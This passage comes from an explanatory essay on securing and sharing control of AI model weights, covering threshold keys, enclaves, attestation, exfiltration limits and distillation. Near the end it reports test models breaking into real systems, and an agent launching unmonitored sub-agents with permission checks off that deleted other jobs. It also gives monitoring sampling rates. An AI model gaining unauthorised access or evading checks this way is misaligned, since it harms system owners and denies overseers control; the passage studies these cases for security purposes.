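when 3pR is small, because the thief has to hold every stage within three consecutive changes. For ten stages with three copies each and a change every 30 seconds, their more exact formula gives a thief with 1 per cent of the machines about one chance in 40,000 over a year. A thief with 10 per cent would succeed, on average, in a little over an hour. The formula assumes that the system reassigns machines at random each time, and the authors propose rules that would make this harder, such as keeping each machine on the same stage.

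Random assignment would not work for five institutions sharing a model, because each would control about 20 per cent. They could each hold one stage permanently, but then all five would have to be present to run the model. Duplicating stages to allow for absences would give smaller groups more of the model. Even without duplicates, two institutions would together hold two-fifths of a working model and could try to train the rest, whereas two holders in a 3-of-5 key scheme learn nothing about the key from their shares.

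Long and colleagues tested everything on single machines, not on a real network. They acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them or easily disable the model, which is a drawback for safety.

### A small secret and a large public remainder

Another proposal would publish nearly all of the model and protect only a small part, without which the rest is useless. *OML*, a white paper by Cheng, Contente and colleagues for the start-up Sentient, called this Open, Monetizable and Loyal AI. The goal was to let anyone run a model at home while its owner still approved and charged for each use.

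*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente et al., 2024) states the goal formally. Let M be the original model and M′ the published version. To use M′ on an input x, a user needs a permission token p, which the owner computes from x with a secret key. M′ should give nearly the same answer as M if the token is valid and a useless answer if it is not, and the check should add very little to the running time. The scheme must withstand an attacker who can examine every number in M′ and has obtained valid tokens for some inputs. The attacker wins by building a copy of the model that works on new inputs without tokens, or by forging a token for a new input.

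If M′ simply ran the model after checking that a digital signature was valid, anyone who could read M′, including the user, could delete the check and keep the model. A phone that checks the signatures on its updates is less vulnerable to this because the manufacturer builds the check into a device that is hard for its owner to alter. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the designer has to entangle the check with the model's own calculations so that removing the check destroys the model.

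Cheng's lecture slides on the proposal, *OML* (2025), cover several ways to do this. Scrambling the program's code only makes an attack take longer. Enclaves shift the trust to the hardware maker. With homomorphic encryption, the owner encrypts every weight and publishes the result, so users can run the model but need the owner to decrypt each answer. Cheng puts the slowdown at about 1,000 times. He also suggests that if the secret part is small enough, several parties could hold it through multi-party computation. A decryption key is small enough. If it were shared this way, the scheme would be the quorum arrangement described earlier, with users supplying the computers.

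Cheng also describes a mixture that needs less computation, which encrypts only a few layers, or runs them in an enclave, and scrambles the rest. The choice of layers would matter a great deal, because a user who runs the public layers sees the inputs and outputs of the secret ones. If the secret part were a single matrix, a few thousand input-output examples would reveal it.

Even with a perfect design, the owner would have to limit how many answers the model gives. Cheng's slides include a theoretical result that an attacker with the published model and unlimited authorised answers can reconstruct what the model does, which is a form of copying through outputs. The holders of a signing key can issue as many signatures as they like without this risk.

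OML 1.0, the version that Sentient's researchers built, drops advance permission. The researchers train secret question-and-answer pairs into each copy of a model, including 24,576 in one version of Llama with 8 billion weights. A company that hosts a copy puts down a deposit and promises to report its usage. It loses the deposit if inspectors ask one of the secret questions, get the matching answer and find no record of permission. Cheng notes that the owner can't take back access once a host has the weights.

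## How far can secure hardware hide weights while they run?

Secure hardware can hide a running model's weights from the server's administrators, the cloud company's software and many remote intruders. It can't hide them from a dishonest chip maker, and it gives much weaker protection against someone with physical access to the server. Unlike multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, it lets the chip work on unencrypted weights, so the model runs at close to its normal speed.

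### From the disk to the arithmetic

On an ordinary server, the weights are encrypted in storage and in transit, and a program on the main processor (CPU) decrypts them into memory. The operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, can then read them. The program sends the decrypted weights to the accelerator, usually a GPU, which keeps them in its own memory while the model is in service. Accelerators also have debugging features, such as memory dumps, that could help an intruder copy the weights.

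A large model needs several accelerators. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 of them. The links between the accelerators mostly carry intermediate results, but someone who collects enough of those results can work out a linear layer's weights.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design that closes most of these gaps. In one version, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them over. In the other, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the rest of the server passes along data it can't read. In both, the accelerator has its own enclave and turns off its debugging features while it works.

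| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | Server with enclaves on CPU and accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| In storage or crossing the network | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In the server's main memory | Readable by the operating system, hypervisor and administrators | Encrypted, and readable only inside the CPU's enclave |
| On the link to the accelerator | Readable | Encrypted |
| In the accelerator's memory | Readable by whoever controls the server | On an H100, unencrypted but closed to the rest of the server |
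| On links between accelerators (mostly intermediate results) | Readable | Depends on the chip; Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation encrypts them |
| In the arithmetic circuits | Unencrypted | Unencrypted |

The H100 was the first GPU with such an enclave, and Nvidia began shipping the feature in July 2023, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. In early 2026 she surveyed public documentation and found no equivalent on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. Developers use a mixture of hardware. Anthropic, for example, runs models on chips from all three companies. A developer that wanted to run its most sensitive weights only inside enclaves would have to keep them off much of its own fleet.

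For accelerators without an enclave, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that attaches them to the CPU's enclave. They call it "not airtight" because the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted. Their analysis also leaves out the links between accelerators, which a trillion-weight model depends on.

### Unlocking the weights on one machine

An enclave protects the weights only if the decryption key reaches that enclave and nothing else. Developers usually encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second one, which stays inside a key management service. The service handles only a few dozen bytes to unlock a terabyte of weights.

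Before deployment, the developer builds the program that will load and run the model and computes its measurement. This is a hash, like the one that witnesses compare at a root-zone ceremony. The developer puts the measurement on a list of approved programs. Whenever a server starts, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The program starts inside an enclave and asks for the key. The service replies with a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
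2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one. The CPU signs a report containing the challenge, the program's measurement and the new public key. If the policy requires it, the accelerator supplies signed evidence too.
3. The service checks the signatures by following a chain of certificates from the individual chip up to its manufacturer, and confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the challenge, the measurement, the firmware versions and the security settings with its policy.
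4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only the enclave holding the private key can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide for companies that host such servers themselves, the model then starts accepting users' requests.

The challenge stops anyone from reusing an old report. The public key inside the report is there to stop a dishonest machine from passing on a genuine enclave's report and collecting the decryption key for itself.

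That second protection is easy to get wrong. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a related protocol for opening a secure connection to an enclave. The protocol checks which software is running but not which server is running it, so a client can verify a genuine enclave and then send its data to another machine. Sardar's group tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. Encrypting the key to a public key inside the signed report should be safer, since the other machine couldn't decrypt it.

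### Checking the program as well as the chip

A matching measurement shows that the server is running an approved program, but the approval may have been a mistake. If the approved program includes a function that exports the weights, it will still pass every check.

Each party that relies on the enclave must therefore be able to read the program's code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design allows this because the program is a generic loader that contains no secrets and can run many models. The parties also need evidence that the server's program was built from that code. If the model's owner builds it alone, the users can't rule out that the owner added code that reveals their data. If the cloud company builds it, the owner has the same worry about the weights. One solution is for each party to build the program from the same code and compare the results, which works only if the build process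 always gives identical output. Anyone can already run a comparable check on the laptop software used in ICANN's ceremonies.

Companies are starting to sell this kind of openness. The Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs its Model Vault service, so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log, export or leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Model Vault uses enclaves to hide customers' data from Cohere and from cloud providers. For shared custody, enclaves would also have to hide the weights from the organisation that runs the machine.

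An AI company that lets a customer run its model on the customer's own servers normally has only a contract to stop the customer from copying it. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, is designed for that case. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique is quoted in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* as saying, "WCM protects the model from the customer."

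The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence a server must supply. The model's builder and its custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The service must be set up in advance to trust a particular manifest, because anyone could write a more permissive one and sign it with their own keys.

Siddique describes a small public demonstration in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The service released the key when the program reported an approved measurement. It refused when the program reported a different one, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". The specification comes with 91 test cases in four levels, and OPAQUE's reference software passes them all.

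These tests show that the software applies the rules correctly, but provide very little evidence about whether any hardware keeps weights secret. The demonstration runs in an ordinary program, uses simulated chip reports and a placeholder key, and loads no model. The 91 tests also rely on simulated certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. No outside body has certified the results.

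OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. Parties need builds to match in this way so they can check each other's. The only evidence for both claims is the company's own word. The specification requires a server to renew its authorisation regularly, and to stop and wipe its key if it fails to. Siddique cautions that a change of state in the software doesn't by itself prove that a real machine has cleared its memory.

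### Where a quorum fits

Attestation can establish that a program is running on genuine hardware, but not whether it should be running today. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a working document for internet standards, treats whether a given release of model information is authorised now as a separate decision. A group of custodians could make that decision in several ways.

The most direct way is to split the decryption key itself among five institutions in a 3-of-5 scheme. When a server asks for the key, each institution sends its own challenge and independently checks the server's report. Three of them then encrypt their shares to the enclave's public key, and the program inside the enclave combines the shares and decrypts the weights. No key service holds the whole key, so an intruder would have to deceive or break into three institutions instead of one.

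In this arrangement, attestation doesn't stop the institutions themselves from decrypting the weights outside an enclave. Any three of them could combine their shares on an ordinary laptop. ICANN's crypto officers can't extract their key this way, because their cards only activate a device that is built never to reveal it.

Custodians could copy ICANN more closely by keeping the decryption key in an HSM that releases it only to approved enclaves, and by requiring a quorum to switch the HSM on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a similar setup for especially risky models. They would keep the key service offline by default and connect it, manually or automatically, only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. A quorum could make that connection. The custodians then couldn't get the key themselves, as long as they couldn't change the HSM's rules.

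Whoever can change the rules for decrypting the weights can get the weights. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an intruder takes over the administrator's account at a cloud provider, grants themselves permission to decrypt, and can then decrypt the weights without using an enclave or holding the key. Requiring three of five institutions to approve a release would achieve little if one administrator could still edit the list of approved programs.

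For models that need protection from the most capable attackers, RAND goes further and advises that an enclave generate the key and that the key never exist anywhere else. This conflicts with the idea of keyholders, because nobody outside the enclave would have a share to contribute toward approving a release. A group could still vote on which program the enclave runs. But if the only enclave with the key lost power and had no secure storage, the encrypted weights would be permanently unreadable. Keeping shares of the key outside the enclave avoids that loss but lets a quorum rebuild the key.

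Approving each release separately would also be impractical. A company with 1,000 servers that each restart once a month would need about 33 releases a day, too many for a quorum to examine carefully. The institutions could instead approve the manifest and let the key service handle individual servers automatically. Because a threshold signature looks like an ordinary one, five institutions could jointly hold the custodian's signing key without changing the software that checks the manifest, provided it accepts a suitable type of signature. They would then be approving every machine that meets the conditions, with no limit on the number unless the policy sets one.

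The custodians would also have to meet for every software update, since any change to the program gives it a new measurement. Removing old measurements is just as important, because an attacker can keep running an approved version with a known flaw to get at the weights until the custodians remove its measurement. The group could allow any one institution to remove a measurement while requiring three to add one. A single institution could then shut down the service, but only until three others restored the measurement.

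### A ten-day slot and an open-ended session

ICANN's crypto officers can see what they are approving, because each signature covers one named list of keys for one ten-day slot. Someone who steals a signature gets only a statement that ICANN was going to publish anyway.

A key release covers every query the server answers afterwards. At ten queries a second, a server would answer about 26 million in 30 days. The holders would see none of them in advance, and the same approval would cover a request for a recipe and a request for help with a cyberattack. To forbid some uses, they would have to build the restrictions into the program and approve its measurement.

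The approval lasts until the enclave's memory is cleared. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the CPU encrypts the enclave's working memory with a temporary key, so a machine that restarts must receive any long-lived secret again. The server's operator decides when to restart, and so has considerable influence over how long the approval lasts. The program could instead shut itself down after a day or a million queries, and the holders would approve that limit along with the rest of the code.

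The operator can also end the session early. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists this among the things its design doesn't prevent, because whoever runs the infrastructure can refuse to start a job or terminate it. An enclave is meant to keep the operator from reading the weights, but it can't make the operator run the model, even when all five institutions want that.

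### An HSM and an accelerator server

Both machines are supposed to use a secret without giving it away, but an HSM has a much easier job.

| | HSM holding ICANN's key | Accelerator server running a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the secret | Small enough to write on a sheet of paper | Up to terabytes |
| Trusted code | Firmware with a limited set of commands | Operating system, drivers, accelerator firmware, machine-learning libraries and the loading program |
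| Work | Nine planned signatures a quarter, plus any fallbacks | Continuous, at very high speed |
| Input | One file, which participants check against a hash | Text from any user |
| Physical access | Two people to open each safe room and a second pair for the safes | Data-centre staff, or the customer who would like a copy |
| Response to tampering | The best-certified devices erase their keys | Little beyond losing the contents of memory when the power fails |

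Speed and size explain much of the remaining difference between AI hardware and an HSM. If a model with a terabyte of weights read all of them for every token, it would have to move 20 terabytes a second to write 20 tokens a second. Many large models read only part of their weights for each token, but they still move enormous amounts of data. That takes a rack of hot, power-hungry chips with fast links between them, and technicians have to be able to replace parts. An HSM does far less work, so it can be a small sealed box in a safe.

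The amount of code in an enclave matters because any serious flaw in it could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the Linux kernel, the packaging software Docker and libraries such as PyTorch among the components that could endanger an enclave. They recommend starting from an empty system and adding only what the program needs. Even then, the enclave would run far more code than an HSM and would constantly process text from untrusted users.

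RAND wants enclaves for dangerous models to be protected against physical attack, and it noted in 2024 that existing GPUs lacked this protection. The highest levels of the FIPS 140 standard require an HSM to erase its keys when it detects someone opening its case. Manufacturers don't generally build accelerator servers to do this.

### Who has the machine

Several published physical attacks defeat the enclaves on current processors, and people with access to the server are best placed to carry them out. Intel (2025) responded to one set of findings by repeating that it considers such attacks out of scope. CyberInsider reported that Intel, AMD and Nvidia had acknowledged those findings and were reportedly considering countermeasures and changes to their threat models, the lists of attacks they promise to resist. When another group published a different attack in September 2026, Intel and AMD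 again said that attacks requiring physical access were outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The researchers said that no simple software patch could fix it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier considers this answer inadequate because, he writes, physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to deal with (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). His objection is strongest for arrangements like the Weight Custody Manifest, where the customer who might want to copy the model also owns the server and the building.

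Physical attacks are less of a concern if the custodians keep the servers on a site they guard together, with precautions like those around ICANN's HSMs. The enclave would then protect the weights from remote intruders and the operator's own administrators, while guards and cameras would deal with the physical risk. This would come fairly close to the protection of an HSM, though many more people would go in and out and the custodians would have to trust much more code.

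An attacker could steal the weights without access to the official site. The key service recognises an enclave by a signature from a key inside the chip. Anyone who extracts that key from any chip of an accepted type, anywhere in the world, can sign a false report and ask for the weights. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether the key that made it is still in the hardware. Chip makers can revoke a key once they learn that it has leaked, but the weights may already be gone. Custodians could reduce the risk by accepting reports only from the individual chips they had installed themselves.

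Parties sharing control of model weights through an enclave would still depend on the chip maker. ICANN also has to trust the company that made its HSM, but that company doesn't have to vouch for the device each time ICANN uses it. Every attestation report from an enclave relies on the chip maker's certificates, so a dishonest maker, or one acting under government orders, could certify a machine that wasn't protecting anything.

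The hardware maker also decides how long the technology is supported. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel would drop SGX, one of its two enclave technologies, after its next generation of server processors. Intel will support existing machines into the early 2030s and wants customers to move to its other technology, TDX. Intel plans to add protected connections between TDX enclaves and devices such as accelerators but has given no date.

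ICANN could change HSM vendors, but custodians of a large model would have fewer alternatives. In elsiejang1's survey, only Nvidia's accelerators had their own enclaves, and the CPUs beside them would usually come from Intel or AMD. All three companies are American, so if Forethought's nine-member project ran its model in enclaves like these, the eight founders other than the United States would rely on American companies to certify that the weights were safe.

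## How do copies get out, and would the keyholders know?

A thief can take a model's weights over the network, carry them out on a drive, or steal the small key that unlocks an encrypted copy. A rival can also train an imitator on the model's answers without taking the weights. Custodians who meet to approve the release of a decryption key would see none of this. A signing key is far easier to smuggle out, but its holders have a better chance of detecting the theft, because the thief must sign something with the key to benefit from it.

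### Four minutes or 250,000 years

Suppose a hacked machine can leak one bit a second, perhaps by switching a light on and off. A 256-bit signing key would leak in a little over four minutes. A terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, so it would take about 250,000 years. Faster channels shorten both times in proportion.

| Speed of the channel | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights | The same weights at half the size |
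|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 250,000 years | 125,000 years |
| 1 kilobit per second | A quarter of a second | 250 years | 125 years |
| 1 megabit per second | Under a thousandth of a second | 93 days | 46 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | Under a millionth of a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |

The large size of model weights protects them very well on a slow channel but hardly at all on a fast one. A signing key is so small that its size never protects it, so a device that guards one has to block even the faintest signal, including small variations in how long a signature takes to compute. This is a good reason to keep the device off every network, as ICANN does.

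A thief doesn't need an exact copy of the weights. Engineers often round weights to save memory, and going from eight bits per weight to four halves the file but loses some quality. Further rounding makes the file smaller still and does more damage, some of which the thief could repair with extra training. Custodians who rely on file size for protection should plan around the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing. A random key can't be compressed this way, but a thief doesn't need all of it. If 30 bits are missing, a computer can quickly test the roughly one billion possibilities against the public key.

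The large size of model weights doesn't protect them if the thief already has the encrypted file. Under OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, for example, the customer stores the encrypted weights on its own servers. A thief with access to them needs only the decryption key, which is typically as short as a signing key. The same applies to encrypted backups and cloud storage, so custodians who let encrypted copies spread are relying on the key alone.

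Size doesn't protect know-how either. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that some of the techniques behind advanced models can leak in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Their main advice is to limit how many people know a complete technique. Unlike someone who steals the weights, someone who learns a technique still has to pay for the training run.

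### Narrowing the exits

Model weights are large, so developers can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the computers that store them. Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its systems monitor for unusual outgoing traffic and can block it. Anthropic expects to eventually set the limits so low that a thief who had taken over much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. It gave no figure for the limits.

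To make a terabyte of weights take a year to leave, a developer would have to hold all outgoing traffic to about 250 kilobits a second. A popular service sends much more than that in ordinary answers. If it writes a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, it sends 32 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers would need just under three days to send a terabyte, or about 290 days if they used only a hundredth of the traffic. The developer can tighten the limit by counting the tokens each server writes and allowing it no more data than those tokens need. It can also keep a running total of the data sent, since a thief who stays below a speed limit still has to move the whole file.

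Legitimate transfers make such limits harder to enforce, because a developer has to copy the weights to each new data centre, and that copy looks much like a theft. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. The report lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits on outgoing data have known gaps.

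None of this stops someone from walking out with a drive. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* applies the point to the cloud companies whose machines run Claude. Anthropic has promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. People at those companies can physically reach the servers, and whether they could get the weights out depends largely on how well enclaves withstand attacks by the machines' owners.

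### Learning from the answers

Cryptographers design signature schemes so that signatures are safe to publish. In the standard test, an attacker can request signatures on any documents they choose, as many as they like. They win if they then produce a valid signature on a new document. A scheme passes only if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

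But the signer must use a new random number for each Schnorr signature, or the key can be worked out. Suppose, in the toy arithmetic with remainders after division by 11, that a signer with the key 7 uses the random number 3 twice. With the challenge 4, the signature is 3 + 4 × 7 = 31, which leaves 9. With the challenge 6, it is 3 + 6 × 7 = 45, which leaves 1. The signatures differ by 8 and the challenges by −2, so anyone who saw both signatures could calculate the key as 8 ÷ (−2) = −4, which is the same as 7 in this arithmetic.

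A developer can't fix a model in the same way. People pay for a model's answers because they contain some of what the model can do, and another model can learn from them. In distillation, a researcher sends many questions to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and adjusts the weights of a smaller "student" model until it gives similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

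Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this covertly with Claude. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them. Anthropic released the report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). An exchange is one request and its answer. The daily averages assume that the activity was spread over the whole period.

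| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

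Outsiders can't easily check these numbers, because Anthropic has the logs and made the attributions itself, but they are far above the level at which Anthropic starts to worry. In its risk report, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker gets roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the student model improves on tests of coding, cyberattack or biology skills. Alibaba's total is about 15,000 times that many transcripts. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the text would take up about 600 gigabytes, more than half the size of a trillion-weight model. No limit on outgoing data would have stopped this, because the servers are supposed to send answers.

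According to Anthropic, the companies mostly used fake accounts, opened through resellers with false identities and stolen cards. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second set. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the results. SenseTime bought transcripts that data vendors had collected from people using Claude through other companies' apps. A rival can therefore train on a model's answers without contacting its developer.

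The student still falls short of a stolen copy. Its builder needs a model to start from and chips to train it, and ends up with different weights that imitate the teacher imperfectly. Distillation also leaves out the teacher's safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic says its own experiments show that general reasoning ability carries over, so a student can become better at dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even if the transcripts barely mention them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because reasoning helps with almost everything.

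Developers can make a model's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also has a smaller model rewrite the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude produces between steps of a task. To test these measures, Anthropic trained models on real transcripts with and without the protections. The models trained on protected transcripts gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the biology results were mixed. Anthropic calls the protection "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

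These measures also hide reasoning from honest users, including any custodian who wants to see why the model did something. The blogger thezvi accepts this tradeoff in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Stronger protection on one model can also push imitators to another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival American company's best model because their safeguards were weaker. Restricting access works better, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers only by invitation.

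### How well are the weights guarded?

RAND's 2024 study divides attackers into five groups by skill and resources and describes a matching security level for each. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the range as opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, with 38 distinct kinds of attack. RAND interviewed 32 experts to estimate who could carry out which attack, and some of them later debated the scores in workshops. Most of the 32 commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the levels are informed judgements, not measured break-in rates.

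Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls for reaching it, adapted from a US government catalogue and aimed at the 31 attacks RAND considers most feasible. RAND thinks a company could put them in place within six to twelve months, so a developer that started on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027.

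The Financial Times reported in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's Security Level 3 (SL-3). It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed to stop a capable state attacker. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said they "should frankly be required" to do more.

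Neither company immediately answered Reuters. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to keep working together, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but their assessment fits what Anthropic had already admitted. In its August risk report, Anthropic says that its protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no leading developer can stop them.

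Rosen thinks better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which would slow development. A company that sells answers over the internet can't isolate its model completely, and RAND's study treats constant online availability as a basic constraint. An HSM that signs once a quarter doesn't need to stay online, so it can be isolated.

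Anthropic also expects stealing weights to become more tempting as developers check customers more carefully and make it harder to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). Custodians who block one of these routes should expect more attempts through the other.

Signing keys have a weakness that model weights lack. If someone found a flaw in the mathematics behind digital signatures, a thief might be able to calculate a signing key from its public key. Nothing would have to leave the HSM, so the guards and cameras would not detect the theft. In the same week as the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Nobody has said publicly whether the discoveries affect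 the mathematics behind digital signatures.

### A secret that can act

A signing key does nothing until somebody uses it, but a running model can write programs, send messages and operate other computers if its developer connects it to the right tools. Its custodians therefore have to consider what the model might do on its own as well as what a thief might do with it.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (International Business Times, *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic then found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers on three occasions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic had switched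 off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests.

Both companies had authorised those models to run, so a quorum that approved the release of the weights would have approved these sessions too. The custodians also might not have learned of the incidents quickly. Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office. Anthropic started looking for such incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed its own case. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of this behaviour.

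Monitoring would have had to be much more thorough to catch the incidents early. According to rud.is, Anthropic's automated monitors examine some kinds of internal traffic in full, but only 0.2 per cent of the kind in which the incidents occurred. If a model misbehaved in 100 separate requests and the monitor picked 0.2 per cent of requests at random, the chance that it would examine at least one of the 100 would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

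In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, an open-ended job on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran with permission checks turned off and no monitoring. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by accident. If an agent had copied something instead, nothing would have been missing.

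### Who would notice?

Someone could detect the theft of a signing key by comparing signatures with the ceremony logs that ICANN publishes. A signature that matches none of the logs would prove that someone had used the key elsewhere. A thief might show a forged signature only to a few victims, whose software would accept it, and the forgery might never reach anyone who checks. But every use risks detection, and the stolen key works only until ICANN changes it.

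Stolen weights are easiest to detect on their way out. A traffic alarm might go off, an access log might show an unfamiliar account, or a drive might be missing. After that, the thief can run the model on their own machines, where nobody else sees the questions or answers. If the thief sold access, the owner could test the model with secret questions like the ones Sentient's researchers trained into their models. If a government used the copy only for its own research, the owner would have nothing to test. Even if the owner did detect a copy, they couldn't recall it.

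Distillation can be detected, if at all, only through customer records. Anthropic looks for accounts that behave alike, tries to trace them to one organisation, and may demand proof of identity. Those checks can't identify the transcripts that SenseTime bought, because the people who generated them were using Claude for their own purposes.

A quorum that approves key releases would see only that an approved program on an approved machine had received the key at a certain time. That record would be the same even if an intruder later copied the weights from memory or a customer saved a million answers. The custodians could learn more if they also controlled what left the network. They could require three of five institutions to approve any increase in the limit on outgoing data, and have every alarm sent to all five. That would mean supervising the operator's network every day, a much bigger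 job than attending a key ceremony, and they still wouldn't know who was training a model on the answers.

Anthropic already requires two people to approve access to its weights. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had improperly obtained an API key (a code that lets software use a model) and could reach Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models. They had been able to use it for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took the weights.

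## Can weights be created, replaced and destroyed under witness, as keys are?

Weights can be handled this way only in part. Witnesses can follow a signing key from its creation to its destruction, and owners who lose control of a key can replace it, which makes the stolen key useless. The makers of a model can give outsiders fairly good evidence of how they trained it, but they can't cancel a stolen copy, and they can reliably destroy only the copies they have kept encrypted.

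### A birth that takes four months

PTI created the root zone's current key in mid-2024. An HSM generates such a key in moments, so witnesses can watch the whole process.

Unlike a key, a model's weights aren't created in a single moment that witnesses could watch. They begin as random numbers and change with every batch of text until the engineers stop training. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on 100,000 chips lasts nearly four months, and the training program regularly saves a checkpoint so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Saving one every hour for 116 days would produce 2,784 checkpoints. Each would usually be larger than the finished model, because it also contains running averages used to adjust the weights. Engineers, storage administrators and technicians on several shifts might be able to reach these files, and a checkpoint from the final week would be nearly as useful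 to a thief as the finished model.

If one backup of a new key goes missing, PTI abandons the key and has to do little more than hold another ceremony. A developer that applied the same rule to its checkpoints would have to write off a training run costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so it would be under great pressure to decide that a missing file had only been misplaced.

### Signing the checkpoints

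Custodians could still witness parts of the process. The simplest step is to hash each checkpoint as the program saves it and have the custodians sign the hash. Five institutions could do this with a threshold signature, without moving the checkpoint itself. If each signed record also contained the hash of the previous checkpoint, the developer couldn't later swap or insert one without breaking every record after it.

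Anyone who receives the file later can then confirm that it is the one the custodians signed for. The signature gives no evidence of how the developer made the file, since a hash of random numbers looks no different from a hash of a trained model. It also gives no evidence of whether other copies exist. An exact copy has the same hash as the original, but changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so custodians searching for stolen copies by hash would miss any that a thief had altered or rounded.

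### Repeating part of the work

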